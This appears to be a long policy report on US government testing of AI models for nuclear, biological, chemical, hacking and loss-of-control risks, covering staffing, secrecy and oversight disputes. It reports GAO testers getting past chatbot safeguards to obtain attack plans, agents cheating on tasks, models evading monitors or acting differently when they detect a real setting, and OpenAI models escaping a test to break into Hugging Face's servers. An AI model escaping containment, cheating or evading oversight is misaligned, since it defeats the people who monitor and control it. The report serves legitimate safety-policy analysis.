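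Breaking Defense, a news site on military technology, read the memorandum as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic, but noted that the NSA was using Claude Mythos and that the waiver clause allowed this. A nuclear test of Claude could qualify on the same basis. But each waiver lasts a year at most, so testers who wanted to compare Claude models from one year to the next would need the White House to keep allowing this.

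If danger tests fall under the same rules as government purchases, a company that loses its contracts may also go untested while the public keeps using its products. The February 2026 order could therefore have stopped the government from testing Claude without making Claude any less available to someone planning a weapon. A testing agreement separate from any sale would help, but it would not keep politics out entirely. CAISI's agreements are not sales contracts, yet its officials have recently been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

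### How many teams would regular testing need?

Suppose relations were good and six developers each submitted five major releases a year. At 30 days each, the 30 campaigns would take 900 days, enough to keep about 2.5 teams working all year without a break. Testing the same models for chemical and biological dangers as well would raise that to about 7.4 teams.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 suggest that five is too low. It released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 followed, and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews their system cards before turning to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had appeared by September, and Mythos 5.2 came in November. That makes at least eight releases, counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one because they share a system card.

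The next table applies both figures to all six developers. Some will release fewer models than Anthropic, so the right-hand column may be too high for the industry. The costs use the midpoint of about $960,000 per campaign.

| | Five releases each | Eight releases each |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 30 | 48 |
| Days of testing | 900 | 1,440 |
| Teams for nuclear testing | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Teams for nuclear, chemical and biological testing | 7.4 | 11.8 |
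| Full-time weapons experts for nuclear testing | 19 | 31 |
| Yearly cost of nuclear testing | $29 million | $46 million |

The $46 million is nearly four times what DOE requested for this work in 2024, and almost a third of the $148 million that Congress gave the whole Nuclear Threat Science subprogramme. The low and high cost estimates put the total at $10 million and $93 million. Congress could find the money more easily than NNSA could find 31 weapons experts. The figure of 31 is based on each campaign taking 1,160 hours of expert time, the midpoint of the earlier estimate, and a full-time expert working 1,800 hours a year.

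In practice, four teams would be too few for 48 campaigns a year, because developers do not space their releases evenly. If releases arrived at random and each test took exactly 30 days, the average wait would be about eight days with five teams and two days with six, according to standard queueing formulas. With four, the queue would grow until the average wait reached many months. Teams also need time to write reports and take leave. If they took two weeks for this after each test, a team's capacity would fall from about 12 campaigns a year to eight, so 48 campaigns would keep nearly six teams fully occupied.

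By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in a little over two years, or about 20 a year. Most were unclassified, and some may have been much smaller than a 30-day campaign. The centre's director, Chris Fall, said in a statement that month that its expanded collaborations with companies "help us scale our work", MeriTalk reported.

### Ways to test more models

Testing fewer releases in full would save the most. Anthropic already does something similar in its own chemical and biological testing, where it may skip expensive methods such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability. This can be reasonable. For example, biology experts who had red-teamed both Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the newer model equally or less helpful.

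If testers fully tested two releases a year from each of the six developers, and gave each developer's other six releases a five-day automated check, the total would fall from 1,440 days to 540. One and a half teams could do that. But a series of small improvements could go unexamined. Suppose a full test required a ten-point rise on the automated check, and each release gained four points over the last (invented figures). After five releases the model would have gained 20 points without triggering a full test. Testers can prevent this by comparing each model with the last one they tested in full, instead of with the release before it. They would still miss an ability that the automated check did not measure.

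Sharing one set of questions among developers would save less. Updating the test accounts for about $165,000 of the midpoint cost. If one update served six models, the average cost of a campaign would fall by about 14 per cent. Shared questions would also make the results easier to compare, but an error in the marking scheme would affect every developer's result, and a leak would spoil the test for all of them. The industry's own efforts cannot replace a secret set. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop shared threat models and evaluations, but it focuses on dual-use nuclear applications, including how a model might help someone target a site that handles nuclear material.

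Automated scoring would save only a small share of the weapons experts' time. Marking 300 answers twice takes 150 hours, about 13 per cent of their time in the midpoint estimate. They spend most of the rest questioning the model, which needs people who can recognise a promising partial answer and pursue it. Automated scoring is also least reliable when a model gives a correct answer that the marking scheme does not cover, and in a test for dangerous capabilities that may be the most important kind of answer.

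A common hosting system would shorten the wait before a test starts, which can last weeks or months and is not counted in the 30 days. NNSA's cloud for Secret Restricted Data is an obvious candidate. Security staff could approve one set of serving software to be reused for each new model, and testers would not have to learn a different system for every developer.

Google and Microsoft might object to placing unreleased models on Amazon's machines, even behind government controls, because Amazon competes with them in cloud computing and sells its own AI models. Keeping several companies' weights together would also create a more valuable target for thieves, and one technical failure or contract dispute could stop every test at once. A host owned by the laboratories would ease concerns about rivalry but not the other problems, and NNSA would have to buy and maintain its own equipment.

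None of these measures increases the number of weapons experts. If NNSA wanted to test every major developer's models with the people it has, it would do best to use shared, automated tests to identify large advances and reserve full campaigns for those.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

A laboratory can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot withdraw the model during testing. DOE's 2024 budget request included a red team for both open-source and commercial models, but NNSA does not appear to have named any open-source models it tested.

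The developer's consent still matters if the aim is to prevent harm. With a closed model, the company can suspend access after a bad result. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 in response to an export control directive from the Commerce Department, and restored customer access to Fable 5 about three weeks later, on 1 July. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw it. A test can therefore stop the release of dangerous weights only if the developer hands them over before publication.

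Testing after publication also shows officials what a weapons programme can already obtain, which may justify closer protection of nuclear material or a search for activity that the model would make easier. It gives testers a better baseline for closed models, too. If a free model already gives an answer, a commercial product that gives the same one adds little for anyone able to run the free model.

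Testers have to make that comparison question by question, because total scores don't show which questions each model answered correctly. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, if an open model answers 70 correctly and a new commercial model answers 75, the commercial model could be right on as few as five of the questions the open model missed, or on all 30. Before the comparison, testers should also remove the open model's tendency to refuse and try fine-tuning it, because anyone who downloads it can do the same.

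Chinese open-weight models fit this approach well because a Chinese developer is unlikely to send unreleased weights to an American nuclear laboratory. Section 4(e) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 may also give the government a reason to examine these models, as it directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten national security. The section does not mention nuclear tests and puts the intelligence agencies in charge, but they could ask a laboratory for help.

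Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private are much harder to test. The laboratory would have to use the developer's own online service, and typing in a classified question would reveal secret information to a foreign company. Testers could therefore send only unclassified questions, and a long series of even those might reveal what interests American specialists. They could estimate the model's ability from its scores on ordinary physics tests or from the same developer's open models, but either estimate could miss specialised knowledge of weapons.

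People also publish far more modified copies of open-weight models than a laboratory could examine. A laboratory would have to test the original thoroughly, find out how much fine-tuning improves it, and then test only the copies that seem unusually capable. Ten full campaigns a year on open-weight models would take about 0.8 of a team.

### Developers without cleared staff

A small company can take part in nuclear testing without its own clearance if the laboratory's staff run the model and send back unclassified findings. The laboratory may also need less help to install a small company's model than a large one's, because small developers often run their models on widely used serving software, while the biggest companies tend to build their own.

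The main constraint is again the testers' time. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* presents its work as a blueprint that "any AI developer can use" to build similar safeguards with NNSA. But following it means a year of red-teaming and then repeated checks of a filter, which NNSA could not offer to every start-up. If 20 small developers each submitted one model a year, testing those models would occupy another 1.6 teams.

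Many of those tests would add little. A small company that adapts an open-weight model often changes the model's style or teaches it about a particular business, and NNSA could then rely largely on its test of the original. For models that a small company trained itself, NNSA could supply an unclassified set of physics questions and ask for the scores. It would then test only the models that scored higher than an open-weight model its experts had already examined.

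Companies might cheat on such a screening test. If the questions leaked into a model's training data, its score would rise, and the laboratory would waste time on a model that was weaker than it looked. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit a version that performed badly. To prevent this, CAISI could run the test itself, which would not require a room approved for nuclear secrets. Having CAISI run it would also give small developers one contact in government, although they would still need a separate arrangement with DOE if their model scored high enough for a classified test.

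## Testing risks other than nuclear weapons

Much of the cost and delay of nuclear testing comes from secrecy, so a government that copied the arrangement for every other danger could pay for protection it did not need. Three questions help to decide whether a risk needs classified testing:

- Are the decisive facts secret, meaning the facts a tester needs to tell a correct answer from a wrong one?
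- Do the experts work inside institutions whose staff hold clearances?
- Would the results be dangerous if they leaked?

The strongest reason to classify a test is that grading the answers requires secret information, which uncleared testers may not see. Where the experts work mainly affects how hard a classified test is to staff. Weapons designers already hold clearances, but a university virologist could wait months for one and be unable to help in the meantime. Dangerous results alone are a weaker reason. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards needs protection, but a company can keep the list on a restricted system and publish only the scores.

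| Risk | Are the decisive facts secret? | Are the experts in cleared institutions? | Would the results be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Many are | Nearly all | Yes |
| Radiological devices | Few, mostly about threats and security | Some; others work for hospitals and regulators | Some would |
| Theft or sabotage at nuclear sites | Often, but they differ from site to site | Some; others work for plant operators | Yes, if they concern a real site |
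| Biology | Few, mostly about foreign programmes and weak points in defences | Some; most work in universities, companies and hospitals | Yes |
| Chemistry | Few, for the same reasons | Some; most work in universities and industry | Yes |
| Hacking | Some, such as unpatched flaws and spies' methods | Some at the NSA, many in private security firms | Yes, until someone fixes the flaw |
| Loss of human control | Hardly any | Few; most work for AI developers and research institutes | Seldom, apart from ways to evade monitoring |

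These answers rest on public information, and officials who read secret threat reports might change some of them.

NNSA tests AI models for radiological and nuclear weapons risks together. The case for secrecy is weaker for radiological weapons because few of the relevant facts are Restricted Data, but adding radiological questions costs little once NNSA's experts are already questioning a model.

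The law also makes open testing easier in most other fields. The "born secret" rule does not cover germs, chemicals or software flaws, so a company can test its own model on these subjects without accidentally creating a classified document.

### Biology and chemistry

Section 3.3(g) of NSM-25, the 2024 memorandum that Trump rescinded in June 2026, gave DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute until 22 May 2025 to draw up a roadmap for classified tests of whether AI models could create or worsen deliberate chemical and biological threats. DOE had until 21 July 2025 to start a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run such tests. Homeland Security would help assess whether a proposed test was feasible and what its results meant. Unlike the nuclear provisions, section 3.3(g) did not set a 30-day limit for testing a model or require DOE to send the President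 a yearly assessment.

The roadmap had to address safeguards to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for work on offensive weapons. This problem is more serious than in the nuclear field, because treaties ban the United States from having biological or chemical weapons, while it can lawfully work on nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so other governments have to judge intentions from what they can see. A secret laboratory where experts asked a model how to make a disease more harmful, and then corrected its answers, could look like a weapons programme. Testers could reduce that suspicion by assessing only written answers, with no laboratory work, by asking treaty lawyers to review the questions, and by doing as much of the testing as possible in the open.

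Outsiders cannot easily establish what officials did before the memorandum lapsed. The roadmap was due to go to the President's national security adviser, and NSM-25 did not require anyone to publish it or announce the pilot, so both could exist without the public knowing. CAISI's May 2026 agreements also allowed for classified tests in these fields. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) went further, reporting that the three companies' models "will be tested in classified environments".

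In July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced an unclassified study of whether a model that can see and hear helps people carry out standard biology tasks, such as growing cells. These tasks are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. A tester can see whether the cells grew, so the study does not need a secret answer key. It can also measure practical skill that a written test would miss.

Written and computer-based tasks are cheaper to run with many people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices who had only the internet, and outperformed experts on some biosecurity-relevant tasks. The models' existing safeguards did not prevent this. Because the control group could search the web, the result is stronger evidence of uplift than a high score by the model alone. It does not show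 that the novices could have done the physical work in a laboratory.

Deep access to a model does not require an American security clearance. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on preventing biological misuse. CyberScoop reported that the company gave the institute models without safeguards, unreleased versions of its protective systems, and access to its internal monitoring models.

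DualChem, a 600-question test that Scale AI published in October 2026, is the clearest example in chemistry of what the government can get without classified testing. Scale built it under a cooperative research agreement with CAISI, and government experts helped set its scope and categories. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn the answers.

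*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models Scale tested answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent without a model and 48 per cent with one. Their assisted score was close to the average for models alone, so they may mostly have passed on the model's answers. Scale's announcement does not specify whether the unassisted chemists could search the web. If they could not, a determined person might have got some of the same gain without a model.

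The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This finding is useful to developers, and Scale could publish it without revealing any dangerous answers. But Scale has a commercial interest in presenting the project as a success, because it hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields.

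Private testers also publish scores for safeguards. The AI testing company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often a single attempt to get a model's help with a chemical or biological weapon succeeds. In November 2026, chemical weapons attempts succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private, so readers can compare models without learning which attacks worked.

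Open tests become less informative over time, however. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide any information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real dangers, so an average score could hide the most important change.

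Classified knowledge would help most when uncleared experts disagree about whether an answer is dangerous. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes transcripts in which public chatbots gave biosecurity experts information about making and spreading biological weapons. AI companies replied that their tools do not give enough information to cause real-world harm. A specialist with classified knowledge of where past weapons programmes failed could judge whether a model had supplied what those programmes lacked or only the easier parts.

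That suggests a large unclassified test followed by a small classified one. If six developers each released five models a year, full 30-day campaigns for both biology and chemistry would take 1,800 team-days, or a year's work for about 4.9 teams. If CAISI instead did the main tests, and one model in five went on to a ten-day classified check in each field (invented figures), the classified work would take 120 team-days, about a third of one team's year. The unclassified test might fail to measure the ability that should have triggered the classified check, so testers should also send on a few models chosen at random.

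### Hacking

Trump renewed the order for classified hacking tests on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Three days later he rescinded NSM-25, which had ordered the classified tests for nuclear risks and given the NSA its earlier testing duty. The executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to create a voluntary framework for developers and a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests for measuring how good a model is at hacking.

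The benchmark determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model while it is still in development, and the NSA's director decides after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn why its model crossed the threshold.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before the public gets it.

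Unlike NNSA's former 30-day limit, this access period may include setup, so time staff spend installing the model and getting approval could shorten the test. A developer that installed a test version before the period began would give the NSA much more time for testing than one that handed over the files on the first day.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so a developer can skip the process and release its model. This provision limits only how officials may read section 3. Congress could still require a licence, and the government keeps its other powers, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models the same month.

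Section 3 does not name DOE, but it mentions "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include the department's laboratories without guaranteeing them a role. The threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but knew a great deal about weapons physics or dangerous viruses. For a covered model, NNSA could ask to use the same 30 days for nuclear questions, with the developer's agreement. That would avoid a separate negotiation, though the model would still have to run on a system approved for Restricted Data.

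On 4 August, Stanciuc reported that, according to a White House official, the government had finished the framework by its deadline. The same day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft went to Washington to review it. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* (Forlini, 2026) called the version they were there to review the current draft. Anthropic took part even though the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was still treating the company as a supply chain risk.

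Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended the meeting and that they agreed to the arrangement. Their agreement does not show that any of them has submitted a model. The government did not publish the threshold, the covered models or the list of trusted partners. In late August, the NSA's deputy director would not identify the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

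In a hacking test, testers typically put a model with programming tools on a copy of a computer network and record how far it gets. Because the attack either works or fails, they need secrecy mainly for the targets. That secrecy is easy to justify, since a realistic test might include a flaw that the software's maker has not fixed, a method that foreign spies use, or the layout of a military network.

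The case for hiding the threshold is more mixed. A developer that knew the exact score could train or present a model so that it scored just below the threshold. But if the threshold is secret, companies cannot tell whether to plan for an extra month before release, and planning will be hardest for small developers with no contacts in Washington.

Testers also have to share hacking results more widely than nuclear ones. If a model reveals something new about weapon design, it is safest to tell as few people as possible, but a flaw in widely used software remains dangerous until the maker learns the details and fixes it. Classifying every finding would help attackers who had already discovered the same flaw. The order therefore sets up a separate clearinghouse to confirm flaws and coordinate repairs.

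### Nuclear sites and energy systems

At the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 workshops, specialists discussed whether AI could help someone attack a civilian nuclear site. They considered the most serious outcomes to be theft of material that could be used in a nuclear device and sabotage that severely harms people and the environment. Either would require an attacker to get past several independent barriers, and the most sensitive material has the strongest protection.

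The experts thought AI might weaken those barriers by combining scattered public information, helping to refine an attack plan, or writing convincing messages to deceive staff. They described these concerns as preliminary, and the workshops did not measure how well any model could perform these tasks. Nuclear operators have long published much about safety and operations. This was less risky when people had to request documents and read them one by one, but a model can search and compare thousands.

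The Forum wants to develop tests that use no sensitive or classified information, which is hard to reconcile with its view that developers need detailed threat information. Testing models on an invented nuclear site could resolve much of this conflict. Testers could write the site's public documents and plant a few weaknesses that a reader can find only by combining several of them. They would then know the right answers and could count how many the model finds.

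Such a test could show that a model was good at this kind of inference, but not whether a real site had the same weaknesses. The site's security staff would have to check that, using security plans that the law protects from public release even when they are unclassified. A filter would also be hard to build, because a question about delivery schedules or staff shifts looks harmless unless one knows the target.

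DOE has two newer facilities for testing AI in energy systems, both at Lawrence Livermore and run with DOE's office for energy-sector cybersecurity instead of NNSA. DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced one of them, Mjölnir, in April. Utilities and technology companies can upload the models they use to plan or run the grid, and Mjölnir runs attacks on those models to measure how likely they are to behave unsafely or leak private data. This tests whether a model is fit for use, because the aim is to protect the model's owner from an attacker.

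Stormbreaker, which followed in July, tests language models and AI agents in simulated power systems and the computers that control industrial equipment, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Users can examine how well a model defends such a system or how it might help someone attack one.

Stormbreaker lets testers change one part of the setup at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails. In a nuclear evaluation, the first method would help detect a setup that fails to bring out the model's full ability, and the second would help avoid question sets on which models already score near the maximum.

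DOE's announcements do not describe either testbed as classified. DOE invites outside companies to take part in both, which strongly suggests that users do not need clearances. Livermore could run a separate copy on a secret network to study attacks on real equipment, but DOE has not announced one.

### What testers found with public chatbots

In spring 2026, Government Accountability Office (GAO) staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by posing as ordinary users, with no special access to the models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that two of the chatbots produced information for attacks with homemade bombs and the other two for attacks on the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours.

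The prompts triggered safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions, in every case, but GAO bypassed them with common techniques. Its staff then used research, surveillance and interviews to check whether the plans were feasible. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that one of the experts GAO consulted was a bomb squad commander at a city fire department.

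GAO assigned the scenarios at random and tried each chatbot once. Four successes in four attempts are enough to show that the safeguards can fail, but they give only a rough idea of how often. If every attempt had the same chance of success, *p*, the lowest value consistent with the result at the 95 per cent level would satisfy:

*p*⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

The true success rate for a tester with GAO's skills could therefore be as low as 47 per cent. A small test is better at finding a problem than at ruling one out, since four failures would still have allowed a success rate of up to 53 per cent by the same calculation.

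GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. The chatbots turned it into plans within hours, which GAO thinks might otherwise have taken a person weeks or months. GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so its estimate of the time saved is weaker than its evidence about the safeguards. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and protections since the tests.

By GAO's count, questioning the four chatbots took less than 48 hours, excluding the work of checking the plans. By comparison, the midpoint estimate for a single nuclear campaign includes 1,160 hours of weapons experts' time. GAO published an unfavourable result without the dangerous parts. It withheld specific answers, did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan, and gave its findings to companies that asked for them. This approach suited questions about bombs and grid attacks because experts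 without access to nuclear secrets could judge the answers.

### Loss of human control

A model could also cause harm by cheating on a task, evading the people who monitor it or acting against its instructions. NSM-25 assigned tests of "system autonomy" to CAISI's unclassified programme. This was sensible because the people who best understand this behaviour mostly work for AI developers and research institutes, and they often need to see the whole record of what a model did to work out why it did it.

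Testers can recognise cheating by an AI agent without classified information, because they know the task's rules. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In its November 2026 report on Gemini 4 Neon, the model cheated in an average of 8.0 per cent of runs across the test.

Testing must be classified when the setting is secret. Before a weapons laboratory lets an agent work on a classified network, its staff would want to know whether the agent tries to open files it has no permission to read, or reports work it has not done. They could find many faults on an ordinary computer with invented files. But a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a real nuclear laboratory, so some testing has to happen there.

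### Which parts of the nuclear arrangement carry over

The table takes four parts of NNSA's arrangement and judges how well each would suit the other fields.

| Part of the arrangement | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Nuclear sites and energy systems | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared experts judge the answers | For a small number of questions | For secret flaws and spies' methods | For real security plans | Rarely |
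| The model runs on a classified system | For those questions only | Yes, for the classified benchmark | Rarely; an invented site can take the place of a real one | Only when the intended workplace is classified |
| Engineers receive a rewritten finding | Yes, often with more detail | For the AI developer; the software's maker needs the full details | Yes, but the site's owner needs the full details | Usually unnecessary |
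| Experts correct a filter using artificial prompts | Yes | Partly, because defenders and attackers ask similar questions | Partly, because many questions look innocent | Little use, because the danger comes from the model's own actions |

The method of correcting a filter with artificial prompts transfers best to biology and chemistry. The work would be easier in those fields than it was for NNSA, because many suitable experts could speak directly to the developer's engineers.

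Secure hosting would also be easier. Secrets about foreign biological programmes are usually National Security Information, so testers could use a Top Secret cloud that is not approved for Restricted Data. The developer's staff would need an ordinary Secret or Top Secret clearance instead of a Q clearance, but the developer would still face the long wait and the foreign-ownership review.

Hacking tests need a classified system more often, but NNSA's setup would be a poor template for them. Nuclear testers can learn a lot from an isolated model that only answers questions, and their main safety concern is protecting those answers. Hacking testers have to give the model tools and a network to attack, so their main safety concern is keeping it from reaching anything outside that network.

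## Checking secret results from outside

Almost nobody outside the laboratory can read the results of a classified nuclear evaluation. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, so a committee that oversees NNSA can ask for the full report. Their staff do need clearances, and few staff members could tell whether an answer about weapons physics was right. A rival developer sees only what NNSA or the tested company decides to share. Members of the public can read what developers publish about their own models or request documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but FOIA does not give them access to Restricted Data.

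### What developers have published

Anthropic's most direct claim is still its August 2025 announcement that it had worked with NNSA since the previous April "to assess our models for nuclear proliferation risks". Anthropic did not disclose the results.

Anthropic publishes much more about other dangers. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The card is more than 200 pages long, and none of its headings mentions nuclear weapons.

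OpenAI has been more open about the limits of its nuclear testing. In its 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI reported testing the model on questions about nuclear and radiological weapons without using classified information or Restricted Data. It concluded that o1, with its safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop such weapons. But it warned that it could not assess some steps in the process and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with DOE. Readers can therefore tell which version of the model the conclusion covers and what the testers lacked. OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether DOE later carried out that evaluation.

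It is unclear why Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have said nothing about NNSA testing. A company might say nothing because no test took place, because its agreement forbids publication, or because it did not like the result.

Outsiders can still compare what companies choose to disclose and identify missing information, though they cannot supply it this way. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that system card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, but did not test the models.

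### The case for secrecy

A test question can reveal a secret even without its answer, because it shows which problems weapons designers consider important. Publishing the questions that produced dangerous answers would be worse, since it would show people what to ask. Publishing even a one-word bad result would show them which model to use until the developer fixed it.

Publishing the threshold for a dangerous result, such as on a hacking test, would let developers aim just below it. It might also show a foreign government how much technical help American officials consider serious.

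If NNSA published only clean results, people would soon learn to read its silence about a test as a failure. It can avoid this by publishing nothing, as it has done so far, or by publishing the same few facts about every test, whatever the result.

### The case against secrecy

Secrecy makes the testers' mistakes harder to discover. If they used the model badly or graded its answers carelessly, a scientist without clearance could not repeat the work and find the error.

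The testers might also be too lenient. Companies take part voluntarily, and the weapons laboratories increasingly rely on their models for research, so officials have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. Political pressure could instead make testers too harsh. During the dispute with Anthropic, an official hostile to the company might have welcomed a bad result. There is no public evidence that anyone at NNSA softened or exaggerated a finding, but outsiders could not easily tell if someone had.

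A company can use a secret test to reassure customers. *Morning Briefing* (2025), from Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons complex, repeated the 96 per cent accuracy that Anthropic had announced for its classifier, although Anthropic had not published the mix of prompts behind that figure. OpenAI cautioned in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to a nuclear test that finds no failures, and readers cannot judge how much caution is warranted without knowing how the test was run.

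Outside groups can investigate an AI incident in detail when they have access to the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the groups used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how some 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack, and published their analysis about six weeks after the incident, on the same day as OpenAI's report. Outside groups could not publish such a detailed account of a nuclear evaluation, because the transcripts might contain Restricted Data.

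### The lawsuit over the testing framework

Executive Order 14409 called for a federal framework for testing AI models before release. The complaint comes from a lawsuit over that framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The order does not require officials to publish the framework or to keep it secret.

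On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a FOIA request for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the rules for deciding who gets early access to a model. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. On 1 September, it sued two White House offices, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that excluded companies cannot know why they were left out.

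Protect Democracy's summary of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), adds that the administration has a record of favouring some companies and retaliating against others. That is the plaintiff's view, but a federal judge in California had already ruled that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic.

The two sides agreed in September to narrow the request, but the government then declined to release the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post on the government's letter of 30 October, reports that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. One was the seven-page framework itself. Another 28 were messages telling AI companies which "trusted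 partners" could have early access to a model. The government said it had drawn those names from confidential customer lists.

The government cited national security as one reason for withholding the framework. The FOIA exemption it cited covers only properly classified information, but in August a White House official who defended keeping the framework private had indicated that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it since then. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

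### What lawmakers and other critics want

In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August, five Democratic senators had already warned that even justified restrictions on new models can do harm when the standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They were responding mainly to the Commerce Department's suspension of two Anthropic models in June. They asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could challenge a decision. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

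At least two of the senators were well placed to receive secret information. Mark Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the letter, sits on that committee and the Armed Services Committee (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). Despite their access to secrets, they evidently had unanswered questions about the rules. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still seeking answers in October.

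A broader coalition of 28 groups wrote to the President on 9 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts of the framework might need to stay secret but wanted its standards, structure and operational details made public. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage.

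Critics have also challenged the secrecy at CAISI, which used to publish some of its evaluations, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. In a letter his office released that month, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked officials to let the centre publish its research where possible. In August, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, announced a similar inquiry from Representative Ro Khanna about the centre's work on Chinese models.

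In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House, where they would answer to the heads of two offices that are defendants in the FOIA case. Some critics fear the centre's findings could be "altered or muted" to please the industry, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money.

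### Do these criticisms apply to NNSA?

Most of this criticism does not concern nuclear testing. The lawsuit does not name DOE, NNSA or the NSA, and the senators' letter is about restrictions that other parts of the government imposed. NNSA is not publicly known to have delayed or blocked a model's release.

The Federation of American Scientists' objection to the NSA's role applies more closely. It argues that when one official both sets and applies the standard, no outside body with the necessary expertise can catch a mistake. NNSA was in a similar position under the 2024 memorandum, which had DOE both write and run the nuclear tests. A mistake there had smaller consequences, since a bad result did not trigger any formal restriction on the model. DOE's duties to report to the President and share results with CAISI provided some outside check, but they ended with the memorandum.

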